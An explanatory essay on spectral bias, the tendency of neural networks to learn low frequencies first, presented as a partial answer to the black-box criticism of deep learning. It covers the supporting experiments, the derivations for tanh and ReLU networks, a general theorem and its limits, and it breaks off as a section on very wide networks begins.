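# Frequency analysis as an answer to the black-box criticism of deep learning: what it explains and what it does not

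## The black-box criticism and what frequency means for a network

Deep learning adjusts the internal numbers of a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. Modern image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation all use it. Since the 1990s researchers have complained that deep learning is a "black box", meaning that it works but nobody can say quite why. Frequency analysis is one reply to this criticism. It treats the function that a network computes as a sum of slow and fast waves, much as a sound engineer treats a chord as a sum of low and high notes, and tracks how each wave changes during training. Mathematicians have had good tools for studying waves since the early nineteenth century, and in some settings they can prove which waves a network learns first.

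### Networks, losses and residuals

A network takes in a list of numbers and puts out a number, or several. With one number x going in and one coming out, a small network has the form

h(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘx + bₘ).

Each term is a "neuron". The activation function σ is a fixed curve. Common choices are tanh, which is S-shaped, and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The a's, w's and b's are adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A deep network passes its inputs through successive rows of neurons, each taking the previous row's outputs, but it is still a function from inputs to outputs.

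Training needs examples, each a pair of an input xᵢ and the wanted output yᵢ. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on all n of them. A common choice is the mean squared error, (1/n) Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The difference inside the brackets, the network's current output minus the target, is the residual. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands of times. (Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version in practice, does the calculation on a small random batch of examples at each step.) For a weight θ the quantity to work out is

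(2/n) Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · ∂h(xᵢ)/∂θ,

where the last factor says how much the output at xᵢ moves when θ moves. The residual multiplies everything. An example that the network already gets exactly right exerts no pull on the weights, and an example with a large residual pulls hard. A theory of training is therefore largely a theory of how the residual shrinks.

A learned rule should do well on new cases as well as on the examples it was learned from. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the case of a shopper at a Groningen market who has tasted some mangoes and wants to predict from colour and softness whether the next one will be good. A rule's empirical error is the share of tasted mangoes it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh mango wrong, which nobody can compute directly without knowing the full distribution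 of mangoes. A rule with low empirical error generalises if its true risk is also low. It overfits if it has matched the tasted mangoes, including their quirks, but fails on new ones.

### Opacity and lack of theory

Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, describe networks as "totally transparent" because anyone with the file can look up the value of every neuron and weight, and can record how each weight changes during training. They say networks are nevertheless called black boxes because people find it hard to interpret how information passes through them, and because nobody knows the general principle behind their training.

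Opacity and lack of theory are different complaints. The first is that nobody can say how a particular trained network reaches its outputs, such as why it reported a tumour on a given scan. The second is that no general account predicts how networks train or explains why they work on new data. Progress on one need not help with the other. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following a single molecule, and a successful theory of deep learning might likewise predict error rates without explaining any individual decision. Conversely, an engineer could trace one network weight by weight and still not know whether the next one would train.

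Frequency analysis mainly addresses the lack of theory about deep learning. It uses waves to describe a network's whole function from inputs to outputs. Two networks that compute the same function have the same frequencies even if their internal workings are quite different, so we can't tell from the frequencies alone which workings produced an answer.

### The complaint about theory, from 1995 to 2017

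In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman published reflections after refereeing papers for NIPS, the main conference on neural networks. He asked, among other things, why networks with very many parameters do not overfit. The conventional wisdom in statistics is that a model with more parameters than data points should be able to fit any data, and so learn nothing from it.

In his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes bets that two researchers made in the same year. Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical understanding of why big networks work well on large data sets. Vladimir Vapnik bet that they would not, with a side bet that he would win anyway if he was the one to work it out. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. He was the leading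 proponent of support vector machines, a rival method that learns only one layer of weights and had a much better theory. Hinton says that both men were wrong, and that slow computers and small data sets held networks back in those years, while theory had little to do with it.

According to Xu, Zhang and Luo (2022), in *Overview frequency principle/spectral bias in deep learning*, Jackel took understanding to mean having a bound like the one for support vector machines, which guarantees a maximum error on new data. Classical statistical learning theory derives such bounds from the capacity of a class of models, roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data. If the capacity is finite and the sample is large enough, then with high probability every model in the class has nearly the same error on new data as on the sample. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and a network's capacity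 grows with its number of weights.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (November 2016) how badly this goes wrong for modern networks. They took CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced the labels with random ones, so one cat might be labelled "truck" and another "frog". The labels no longer had any relation to the pictures that a network could learn. They then trained standard networks on this data with the same settings as for the original labels. The results below are percentages of correct answers for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly cropped copies of the pictures, two common precautions against overfitting.

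| Network | Weights | True labels: training / new pictures | Random labels: training / new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100 / 85.75 | 100 / 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100 / 52.39 | 100 / 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

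Guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy, so the networks had memorised the scrambled labels and learned nothing of use. Training took only a small constant factor longer than it did on true labels. The networks could still fit the data when the experimenters shuffled the pixels or replaced the pictures with noise. On ImageNet, which has about a million pictures and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent accuracy on random labels without retuning.

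The argument that Zhang and colleagues drew from this is short and hard to escape. The network, its size and the training method were the same in both columns. Only the labels differed, and the accuracy on new pictures fell from 85.75 to 9.78 per cent. So no explanation that refers only to the network, its size and the training method can account for the good result. That rules out the standard measures of capacity. One of them, Rademacher complexity, is the average over random signs sᵢ = ±1 of the best score that any model h in the class can reach on

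(1/n) Σ sᵢh(xᵢ).

In words, it measures how well the class can match coin flips. The experiment shows that networks match coin flips almost perfectly, which puts the measure near its maximum of 1, and the resulting ceiling on error is so high as to be empty. Another approach, uniform stability, measures how much the trained model changes when one example changes, and it fails for a related reason: it takes no account of the labels. The precautions against overfitting do not rescue the classical picture either. They add a few points of accuracy, but the networks generalise tolerably without them, and with them a large Inception network still fitted most of the random labels. (AlexNet with weight decay was an exception and failed to converge.)

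*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on LessWrong, shows how large the mismatch is. Taken at face value, the classical results imply that no network with even 100,000 parameters should be useful on new data. Ten years after the paper it discusses, the puzzle is still open. Sterkenburg and colleagues review the newer explanations, most of which hold that training tends to select "simple" models from the many that fit the data perfectly. They find no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to low error on new cases.

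The quarrel became public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted the Test of Time award at NIPS and told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. Yann LeCun of Facebook replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that young technologies normally work before there is a theory to explain them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light despite knowing they are elsewhere. He said that anyone unhappy with the state of understanding should work on the theory.

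The two men hardly differed on the facts. LeCun agreed that theory had not caught up with practice, but he objected to treating this as a disgrace.

### The claim for frequency

Xu, Zhang and Luo begin their overview with the same comparison to alchemy. Their model of a successful theory is chemistry, which explained what alchemists could and could not make. Reactions can combine elements into compounds but cannot turn bronze into gold. (They attribute this to the conservation of mass, but it actually follows from the conservation of elements.) They think a theory of deep learning should likewise explain what networks do easily and what they do badly, and that frequency can explain both.

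At the start of their chapter on theory, Xu and colleagues write that one advantage of the approach is that "frequency can often be theoretically analyzed". They consider this especially important because critics call deep learning a black box for its lack of theoretical support. They claim only that theorists can often analyze this quantity, not that anyone now understands deep learning.

A quantity can be easy to analyse and still explain little, as the random-label experiment shows for the number of weights in a network. LeCun's street light is a fair worry about frequency too, since people may study it because it is easy to analyse. But frequency has the advantage of describing the target function as well as the network. If two nearly identical pictures of cats have the same label, the target function hardly changes between them, but if their labels are random, it may jump from one value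 to another over a tiny distance, which requires high frequencies. So the true and random labels of the same pictures differ in frequency, even though every measure of the network's size is the same for both. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 magazine version of the random-label paper, sets the minimum requirement that any proposed measure of generalisation must differ between real and randomised data. Frequency can meet that requirement, but this is far from enough to explain why networks generalise.

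Xu and colleagues think that the many theorists who prove theorems about idealised networks have struggled to explain networks in general. They prefer to begin, as physicists often do, with an experiment simple enough to observe directly. A network with one input and one output computes a curve that we can plot, whereas even a network that reads handwritten digits computes a function of 784 variables, which nobody can plot.

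### What a Fourier transform does

The curve in their first illustration is sin(x) + sin(5x). As x runs from 0 to 2π, the first part rises and falls once and the second part five times. The sum looks like one broad hump and one broad dip with ripples along them. A person who saw only the graph would have to guess at the formula, but the Fourier transform recovers it.

It does so by comparison with test waves. Take a test wave, say sin(5x), multiply it by the curve at every point, and average the result over the whole stretch. The curve's own sin(5x) part, multiplied by the test wave, gives sin²(5x), which is never negative and averages ½. The sin(x) part gives a product that is positive as much as it is negative and averages zero. So the test wave detects a wave of its own frequency and ignores the other. With sin(3x) as the test wave, both products average zero, and the conclusion is that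 the curve contains nothing at frequency 3. For n evenly spaced samples f(x₀), …, f(xₙ₋₁) the whole procedure fits in one line:

f̂(k) = (1/n) Σ f(xⱼ) e^(−i2πjk/n).

Here k is the frequency under test and the sum runs over the samples j. The exponential with the imaginary unit i is a compact way of testing against a cosine and a sine together, so that a wave counts wherever its peaks happen to fall. The size of f̂(k), plotted against k, is the spectrum. For sin(x) + sin(5x), sampled over one full stretch, it has a spike of height ½ at frequency 1, another at frequency 5, and nothing between them. (The formula also gives mirror images at −1 and −5, which carry no new information.)

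The values f̂(k) are enough to rebuild the samples exactly. The transform of a difference is also the difference of the transforms. Since the residual is the network's output minus the target, its transform at each frequency is the output's transform minus the target's, so one can follow the error frequency by frequency during training. For example, if the target is sin(x) + sin(5x) and the network currently outputs exactly sin(x), the residual is −sin(5x), and all of the remaining error is at frequency 5. The networks in the overview pass close to sin(x) before fitting the full curve, an instance of the tendency called spectral bias or the frequency principle.

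For a function of several inputs, the frequency k becomes a list (k₁, …, k_d) with one entry per input, and the test wave becomes e^(−i2πk·x), where k·x is short for k₁x₁ + … + k_dx_d. The entry kⱼ sets how fast the wave oscillates when the j-th input changes and the others stay fixed. The mango rule has two inputs, colour and softness. If one straight line separates good mangoes from bad in the square they form, the rule consists mostly of slow waves, plus some fast ones from the sharp border. If the square is divided into many tiny good and bad patches, fast waves dominate.

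### Response frequency and image frequency

The word "frequency" has two meanings for images, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish them in *Frequency Principle*. Their example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, 784 in all.

An MNIST picture is a function that takes a horizontal and a vertical position and returns the brightness at that point. The frequency of this function is the image frequency, which measures how fast brightness changes across neighbouring pixels and does not depend on any network. A uniformly grey picture has only frequency zero, while a sharp pen stroke contributes high frequencies.

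A network that tells zeros from ones computes a function f(x₁, x₂, …, x₇₈₄) whose inputs are the brightnesses of the 784 pixels and whose output is ideally 0 or 1. The frequency of this function, called the response frequency, measures how fast the output oscillates as the brightness of a pixel changes. Response frequency has 784 entries, while image frequency has two. A network that sorts pictures into ten classes has ten outputs, each with its own response frequency. Xu and colleagues note that if f has strong high frequencies, a small change to a pixel may cause a large change in the output. This is one way to think about adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change the network's answer. Spectral bias concerns response frequency, so from here on "frequency" alone means response frequency.

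A function can detect high image frequencies while having a low response frequency, or the reverse. The function x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + …, which adds and subtracts the pixels in turn, gives zero on a uniformly grey picture and its largest value on a picture of the thinnest possible vertical stripes. It therefore detects the highest image frequency that the grid can hold. Yet its output changes at a constant, gentle rate as any pixel brightens, without oscillating, so its response frequency is about as low as it can be for a function that isn't constant. The function sin(1000m), where m is the average brightness of the picture on a scale from 0 to 1, has a very high response frequency. Its output goes through a complete cycle whenever m changes by about 0.006, even when the pictures are uniformly grey and so have an image frequency of zero.

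Confusing the frequencies in an image with those of the function a network computes leads to invalid arguments. Networks learn low frequencies first, but this does not imply that they learn the blurred outlines of objects before their edges and textures. The stripe detector above depends entirely on fine detail and is still a low-frequency function. Similarly, if blurring the training images lowers accuracy, the result helps show which image frequencies carry the information, but it neither supports nor refutes spectral bias.

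The two frequencies are easy to confuse because they are the same in one common experiment. The overview describes a network trained to reproduce a single photograph, the well-known test picture of a cameraman. The network takes the two coordinates of a position as inputs and outputs the brightness there, so the photograph is the target function, and a sharp edge in it is a fast change in the response. After 80 training steps the network's version is a coarse smudge, and the detail is still filling in at step 58,000. In that experiment, the network does learn blurred shapes before edges. But a network that classifies whole photographs takes brightnesses as inputs instead of positions, so learning slow waves first does not imply learning blurred shapes first.

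## Why low frequencies come first in one dimension

In the summer of 2018, two groups independently trained networks on one-dimensional curves and tracked the frequency spectrum of the output during training. Both found that the networks learned the target's low frequencies before its high ones. For a network with one hidden layer, a few lines of algebra explain this order and suggest how to remove it.

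### The founding experiments

The standard illustration, which Xu and colleagues describe in their overview, is the curve sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x) at 201 evenly spaced points between −3.14 and 3.14. Its three parts have frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and equal amplitudes. The network has four hidden layers of 200, 200, 200 and 100 neurons. Its starting weights are random numbers between −√(1/m) and √(1/m), where m is the number of inputs to the neuron in question. During training on the mean squared error, the experimenters repeatedly take the Fourier transform of the output h and compare it with that of the target f:

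Δ(k) = |ĥ(k) − f̂(k)| / |f̂(k)|.

This is the relative error at frequency k. It is 1 at every frequency of the target if the network outputs zero everywhere, and 0 if the fit is perfect. The error fell very fast at frequency 1, much more slowly at frequency 3, and last at frequency 5.

The overview reprints the plot of this result from a 2019 paper, in which Xu and colleagues describe a different network, with a single hidden layer of 8,000 tanh neurons. They trained it with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The discrepancy probably matters little, because in their first paper, from 2018, Xu and colleagues report the same order for networks with one to tens of hidden layers and tens to thousands of neurons per layer, with both tanh and ReLU, and with several training methods.

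An experiment in the 2018 paper tested whether a network simply fits the largest component first, which could explain why low frequencies come first if the largest component of most natural curves is a slow one. The target was sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 to form a staircase, at 600 points between −10 and 10. The network fitted the peaks of the spectrum in order from low to high frequency, even though the fastest wave was three times as large as the slowest.

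Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) tested the same suspicion more strictly in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. Their target was a sum of ten sine waves that complete 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between x = 0 and x = 1, each shifted sideways by a random amount. They trained a ReLU network, six layers deep and 256 neurons wide, on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps, using all the points at every step so that random batches could not affect the result. Every 100 steps they recorded the amplitude of the output at each of the ten frequencies and divided it by the amplitude in the target. In one version all ten waves had amplitude 1, and in the other the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Averaged over ten runs, the network learned the low frequencies first in both versions.

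Even the fastest wave in this target has four sample points per cycle, twice the minimum needed to identify it, so sparse data cannot explain the delay. But the measurement compares only amplitudes, so a wave of the right height in the wrong place would count as learned. The relative error that Xu and colleagues use avoids this problem because it subtracts the two transforms before taking the magnitude of the difference.

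Rahaman and colleagues also tested how well each wave survives changes to the trained weights. They fitted a network to a target made of waves with frequencies 10, 15 and so on up to 50, all of amplitude 1, then moved the weights a set distance in a random direction and measured how much of each wave was left. Across 100 random directions, the high frequencies shrank far more than the low ones. They interpret this, naturally enough, to mean that many weights must work together precisely to produce a fast wave, so only a small part of the space of possible weights produces one. This finding concerns trained networks and does not by itself explain the order in which frequencies are learned.

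### The spectrum of a single neuron

Xu (2018), in *Understanding training and generalization in deep learning by Fourier analysis*, gave the first version of the usual explanation, and Xu and colleagues made it more precise the following year. It begins with one neuron, σ(wx + b), where σ is tanh. The Fourier transform now runs over the whole line instead of a list of samples:

f̂(k) = ∫ f(x) e^(−ikx) dx.

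With this convention sin(5x) still has frequency 5. For tanh itself the transform has size

|σ̂(k)| = π / sinh(π|k|/2), where sinh(u) = (e^u − e^(−u))/2.

Once u is larger than about 2, the term e^(−u) hardly matters, and the amplitude is close to 2π·exp(−π|k|/2), which falls exponentially as the frequency rises. Tanh is smooth, and only curves with jumps, corners or very tight bends contain strong high-frequency waves.

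The weight w squeezes the curve horizontally. With w = 5 the S climbs five times as steeply as with w = 1, and the spectrum stretches by the same factor, so the neuron contains more of the fast waves. The bias b slides the curve sideways, which moves the peaks of the waves without changing their size. The spectrum of the neuron therefore has size

π / (|w| sinh(π|k|/(2|w|))) ≈ (2π/|w|) · exp(−π|k|/(2|w|)).

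The transform of the whole network's output is the weighted sum of its neurons' transforms.

### From the spectrum to the gradient

The next step is to split the loss by frequency. Write A(k) for the size of the residual's transform, |ĥ(k) − f̂(k)|. Parseval's theorem equates the squared error added up over all positions with the squared error added up over all frequencies, apart from a constant:

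∫ (h(x) − f(x))² dx = (1/2π) ∫ A(k)² dk.

As with the test waves, the product of two waves of different frequencies averages to zero, so the mean square of a sum of waves has no cross terms. Suppose the target is sin(x) + sin(5x) and the network currently outputs 0.9 sin(x) + 0.2 sin(5x). The residual is −0.1 sin(x) − 0.8 sin(5x), and its mean square is ½(0.01) + ½(0.64) = 0.325. The first term is frequency 1's share of the loss, and the second is frequency 5's, which is almost all of it.

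Since the loss is a sum of separate losses L(k) = ½A(k)², the gradient is a sum too. Take the output weight a of one neuron. Raising a adds a little more of that neuron to the output, so at frequency k it changes the output by the neuron's own spectrum at k. The chain rule then gives

|∂L(k)/∂a| = A(k) × (size of the neuron's spectrum at k) × (a number between 0 and 1).

The last factor depends on how well the neuron's wave lines up with the wave in the residual. The derivatives with respect to w and b contain the same exponential with other terms in front. For any parameter θ of the neuron,

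|∂L(k)/∂θ| ≈ A(k) · exp(−π|k|/(2|w|)) · F,

where F varies slowly with k compared with the exponential when w is small. The error at a given frequency thus pulls on a weight in proportion to two quantities: how large that error is, and how much of that frequency the neuron contains. A smooth neuron contains very little of the high frequencies, so even a large error there hardly moves its weights.

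If the errors at k = 1 and k = 5 are equally large, the exponential factor is exp(2π/|w|) times larger at k = 1. The table gives this ratio for several weights, next to the ratio for the neuron's exact spectrum, which has sinh in place of the exponential.

| Size of w | Ratio of the exponential factors, k = 1 to k = 5 | Ratio of the exact neuron spectra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 287,000 | 287,000 |
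| 1 | 535 | 560 |
| 2 | 23 | 29 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

The exponential is an excellent approximation for small weights, but for large ones it understates the advantage of the low frequency, at least for output weights. A tanh neuron with a very large w is nearly a step function, whose spectrum falls as 1/k, so the exact ratio never drops below 5. For biases, the derivative has an extra factor of k, which divides the exact ratio by 5, leaving about 112 at w = 1 but only 1.4 at w = 5.

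Xu and colleagues turn the estimate into two theorems. The first concerns any two frequencies present in the target, with the inner weights w chosen at random from a ball of radius δ around zero. The share of choices for which the lower frequency has the larger gradient at every parameter is at least 1 − C·exp(−c/δ), where c and C are positive constants. This share approaches 1 very quickly as δ shrinks. The exceptions are choices that make the lower frequency's alignment factor almost zero.

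A stronger pull on the weights need not mean a faster fall in the error, since every weight affects both frequencies at once. The second theorem deals with this for a target that has just two frequencies. Let g₁ and g₂ be the derivatives of L(k₁) and L(k₂) with respect to one weight, where k₁ is the lower frequency. Gradient descent moves that weight at the rate −(g₁ + g₂), so the two losses change at the rates

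dL(k₁)/dt = −Σ (g₁² + g₁g₂) and dL(k₂)/dt = −Σ (g₂² + g₁g₂),

with the sums running over all the weights. The product g₁g₂ appears in both and cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference is −Σ (g₁² − g₂²), which is negative whenever g₁ is larger in size than g₂ at every weight. By the first theorem this is true for almost all small inner weights, so the low-frequency error falls faster. The high-frequency error can even rise for a while, if the products g₁g₂ are negative.

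The formula also indicates when the high frequency begins to dominate training. As training reduces the low-frequency error, A(k₁) shrinks until the two frequencies contribute equally to the gradient. With frequencies 1 and 5 and w = 1, the exponential factors give equal contributions only when the error at frequency 1 is about 1/535 of the error at frequency 5, by which time the network has fitted the slow wave almost perfectly. At w = 5, the contributions are equal when the slow wave's error is still more than a quarter of the fast wave's, so the network learns the two largely at the same time. Xu proves a version of each case. If the weights are small enough, the low-frequency error is already tiny when the gradients become equal. If the high-frequency error is large enough, it disturbs the low-frequency fit before that fit has converged.

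This may be why larger amplitudes at high frequencies did not reverse the order in the experiments. Tripling a wave's amplitude cannot make up for a factor in the hundreds.

### What the derivation idealises

The most serious simplification in the derivation is the infinite line. The 8,000-neuron network started with weights whose standard deviation was 0.1. At w = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 2 × 10²⁷ times larger at k = 1 than at k = 5. If that ratio held in the experiment, the network would have received practically no signal about sin(5x) until its weights had grown much larger. But the experimenters computed their spectra between −3.14 and 3.14, where a neuron with w = 0.1 is nearly a straight ramp. A discrete Fourier transform treats the end of this interval as joined to its beginning, which adds an artificial jump to the ramp and makes its amplitudes fall only about as fast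 as 1/k. The derivation therefore gives a reason for the order, but its enormous ratios do not apply to that experiment. The target is also idealised, because a sine wave that continues forever has infinite total squared error against zero, so Parseval's formula in the form above does not strictly apply to it.

Real training also uses a finite number of points. On n evenly spaced points, waves with k and k + n cycles over the interval take the same values, so training cannot correct them separately. The derivation does not include this limit.

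Both theorems describe a moment when the inner weights are small. They do not cover how the weights change during training, and if the weights grow, the advantage of the low frequencies shrinks. Some evidence suggests that this growth is modest in large networks. Xu trained tanh networks with hidden layers of 800, 400, 200 and 100 neurons on the MNIST digits, using initial weights with standard deviations of 0.06, 0.2 and 0.6, and the average size of the weights changed only slightly in each case. In small networks it can change considerably.

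The derivation covers one input, one hidden layer, tanh neurons, squared error and plain gradient descent. Several of the experiments used Adam, which the theorem does not cover. The argument probably still holds, because Adam rescales the whole gradient of each weight without changing the mixture of frequencies within it. Xu argued informally that depth, width, extra inputs and other activation functions should make no qualitative difference, because the spectrum of a continuous function still decays at high frequencies. ReLU is the most important case to check, because its corner prevents its spectrum from falling exponentially.

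### Why ReLU networks behave similarly

A ReLU neuron is linear except at the kink where its flat part meets its ramp, and the spectrum of a kink falls as 1/k². The amplitude at k = 1 is therefore 25 times the amplitude at k = 5. Unlike the ratio for tanh, this ratio does not depend on the weight w, because a larger w only makes the ramp steeper, which multiplies every amplitude by the same factor.

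With d inputs instead of one, a ReLU network cuts the input space into regions with flat sides and computes a different linear function on each, like a sheet of paper with many straight creases. Rahaman and colleagues calculate the Fourier transform of such a function exactly, for any width and depth. In almost every direction, the amplitude falls as k^−(d+1) when k is large. In directions at right angles to the faces between neighbouring regions, it may fall only as k^−2.

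The two-input case shows why direction matters. A wave that travels at right angles to a crease is at the same point in its cycle along the whole crease, so the contributions from all parts of the crease add up. A wave that arrives at another angle is at different points in its cycle along the crease, and most of the contributions cancel, leaving only those from the ends. With d = 2, the amplitude falls as k^−2 in the first case and k^−3 in the second, which are not very different rates. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST network, the rates are k^−2 and k^−785. "High frequency" is therefore an incomplete description in many dimensions, since a ReLU network can produce fast oscillation far more readily along some directions than along others. With one input, both rates are k^−2, the rate for a kink.

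A decaying spectrum shows what a network can easily produce, but not necessarily what it learns first. Rahaman and colleagues give two arguments connecting them, one of which relies on the size of the weights. The amplitude at each frequency has an upper limit that grows with the number of linear regions and the function's steepest slope, and that slope cannot exceed a product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. Gradient descent can raise these sizes only gradually, so the network fits high frequencies later. In the ten-wave experiment, the sizes did rise as the network fitted higher frequencies.

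Xu objected that in a large network the weight matrices hardly change in size during training, so the ceiling hardly moves, yet the low frequencies still come first. This seems decisive against the ceiling as a general explanation of the order. But the size of the weights can limit which frequencies a network reaches at all, even where it does not set the order. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a single sharp spike, whose spectrum is equally strong at all frequencies. They capped the size of every weight, and a tighter cap kept the network from reaching the higher frequencies. Extra depth helped considerably, and extra width helped less.

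The other argument is closer to the one for tanh and avoids the objection. Differentiating a ReLU network with respect to its weights weakens the decay of the spectrum by at most one power of k. If the output's amplitude falls as k^−(Δ+1) in some direction, the residual in that direction can change no faster than a constant times k^−Δ. For a network with one input, Δ is 1, so this limit falls as 1/k. Because it is only an upper limit at each frequency, it rules out fast change at very high frequencies but does not prove that low frequencies change quickly.

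### A theorem for general deep networks

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result for networks of any depth with any number of inputs. They choose a cut-off frequency η and split the squared error R into a part from frequencies below η and a part R⁺ from frequencies above it. They then bound the share of the change in the loss that comes from the high part:

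|dR⁺/dt| / |dR/dt| ≤ C / η^r.

The constant C does not depend on the cut-off. The power r depends on how smooth the activation function, the target and the data density are. If s is the number of times all three can be differentiated with their derivatives staying finite, r can be as large as 2s − 1. Tanh has derivatives of every order, so with a smooth target and density r can be arbitrarily large, and the share falls faster than any fixed power of the cut-off. ReLU has s = 1, so r = 1.

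The proof generalises the idea behind the tanh calculation. If the activation function is smooth, so is the whole network, and so is its derivative with respect to each weight. Smooth functions have weak high frequencies, so the part of the gradient at frequencies above η is small. This limits how fast the high-frequency error can change.

The bound above holds from the start of training up to any time at which the gradient has not vanished. Luo and colleagues also prove two related bounds for the smaller range r ≤ s − 1. One covers any period in which the squared error at least halves, and multiplies the bound by the square root of the period's length. The other holds for all time with a single constant if training converges to a perfect fit where every small change in the weights increases the loss to second order. Both also apply to many losses other than the squared error.

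The assumptions are worth spelling out:

- The data form a continuous distribution, which amounts to an infinite number of examples.
- The target and the density of the data are smooth, and only a bounded region of inputs counts.
- The weights stay below some fixed size throughout training.
- Training follows the gradient continuously, without discrete steps or random batches.

The result for all time is especially demanding because its condition on the final fit fails if some small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. This is usually the case in a network with more neurons than it needs, since many different settings of the weights produce the same function. The results for ReLU are also weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Since s − 1 is zero for ReLU, neither companion result gives it any decay, and only the early-training bound for squared error applies.

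In an accompanying experiment, a tanh network with hidden layers of 200 and 50 neurons learned to fit a sum of 500 sine waves, sin(jx/10)/j for j from 1 to 500, at 300 points between −3.14 and 3.14. Early in training, the relative error was small only at the lowest-frequency peak of the spectrum. Near the end, the network had only the high-frequency peaks left to fit. Replacing the squared error with a fourth-power error gave similar results.

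Yet the later overview by Xu and colleagues, who include three of the theorem's four authors, calls the theorem "too coarse-grained" to separate the effects of different network structures. For example, a small network and an enormous one with the same activation function get the same power of η. With r = 2, doubling the cut-off reduces the bound to a quarter, but no formula supplies a useful value for C. If C were 10,000, the bound would drop below 1 only for cut-offs above 100, so it would not show whether frequencies 1, 3 and 5 are learned in that order. The theorem also gives no learning rate for any particular frequency, unlike the exact results for very wide networks. The proof uses almost nothing specific to neural networks, and Luo and colleagues remark that it extends to any model with adjustable parameters that satisfies the same smoothness estimates. The theorem therefore supports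 the claim that the tendency is widespread, but explains little about deep learning in particular.

### Where the order breaks down

If the order comes from the decay of the neuron's spectrum, a neuron whose spectrum rises with frequency should upset it. (So can a loss that contains derivatives of the output.) Xu and colleagues test this with the Ricker function, a central bump with a dip on either side:

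σ(x) = (π^(1/4)/(15a)) · (1 − (x/a)²) · exp(−½(x/a)²).

The parameter a sets the width of the bump. The spectrum of a neuron with weight w starts at zero, rises to a peak at k = √2·|w|/a, and then falls, so a narrower bump moves the peak to a higher frequency. For a first-layer weight of 0.5, the average size in this set-up, the peak is at about 2.4 when a = 0.3 and about 7.1 when a = 0.1. The second peak is above every frequency in the target, which was again sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). Everything else was the same as in the original experiment.

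With a = 0.3, the low frequencies clearly converged first. With a = 0.1, no frequency converged faster than the others. This is good evidence that the activation function matters, since nothing else had changed. But the result doesn't fit the theory neatly, because Xu and colleagues had expected that the order might reverse up to some frequency, and instead it disappeared. The network had four hidden layers, and the spectrum of a single neuron is at best a rough guide to how such a network behaves.

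Both networks fitted the training points. Between those points, the one with a = 0.3 gave a smooth curve and the one with a = 0.1 oscillated strongly. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that learning low frequencies first matters for good performance on new data. But the two networks differed in their initial output as well as in the order in which they learned. The output with a = 0.1 already oscillated strongly before training and kept oscillating at the test points throughout, so the bad result may be due as much to the initial output as to the order of learning.

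Large initial weights raise the same issue, even with an ordinary activation function. In the 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues twice trained a tanh network with four hidden layers to fit a staircase version of the line y = x, with steps of height 0.5. They used 600 training points between −1 and 1 and 1,200 test points. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, the initial output was flat, and the trained network did well at the test points. When the standard deviation was 10, the initial output fluctuated wildly. The network still learned the training points but overfitted badly, and the researchers found it hard to see any clear order in which it learned the frequencies.

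Xu found a milder version of this with a photograph. The network was trained on the brightness of every second column of pixels and then predicted the columns in between. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.08, the test error was very close to the training error, and the four strongest low-frequency peaks along one row of the picture converged in order. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the network still fitted the training pixels, but its predictions for the missing columns were noisy, and the four peaks no longer converged in a clear order.

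The tanh formula explains the blurred order, since the advantage of low frequencies shrinks as |w| grows. Explaining the noise between the training points also requires the fact that a finite sample identifies only a limited range of frequencies. The data do not determine how training should change frequencies above that range, so the trained network tends to keep the high frequencies it started with. These are almost absent if the starting weights are small, but substantial if the weights are large. A smooth result therefore depends on a smooth initial function as well as on the order of learning. Most practitioners get a smooth initial function without thinking about it, because they start their networks with small random weights.

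## Exact learning rates for very wide networks

For a network with an extremely wide hidden layer, theorists can calculate the learning rates that the general theorem leaves out. Training barely changes the individual weights of such a network, so the equations that describe its learning become linear and can be solved exactly.

### Why width makes training linear

The theory usually starts from a network with m hidden neurons in the form

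f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

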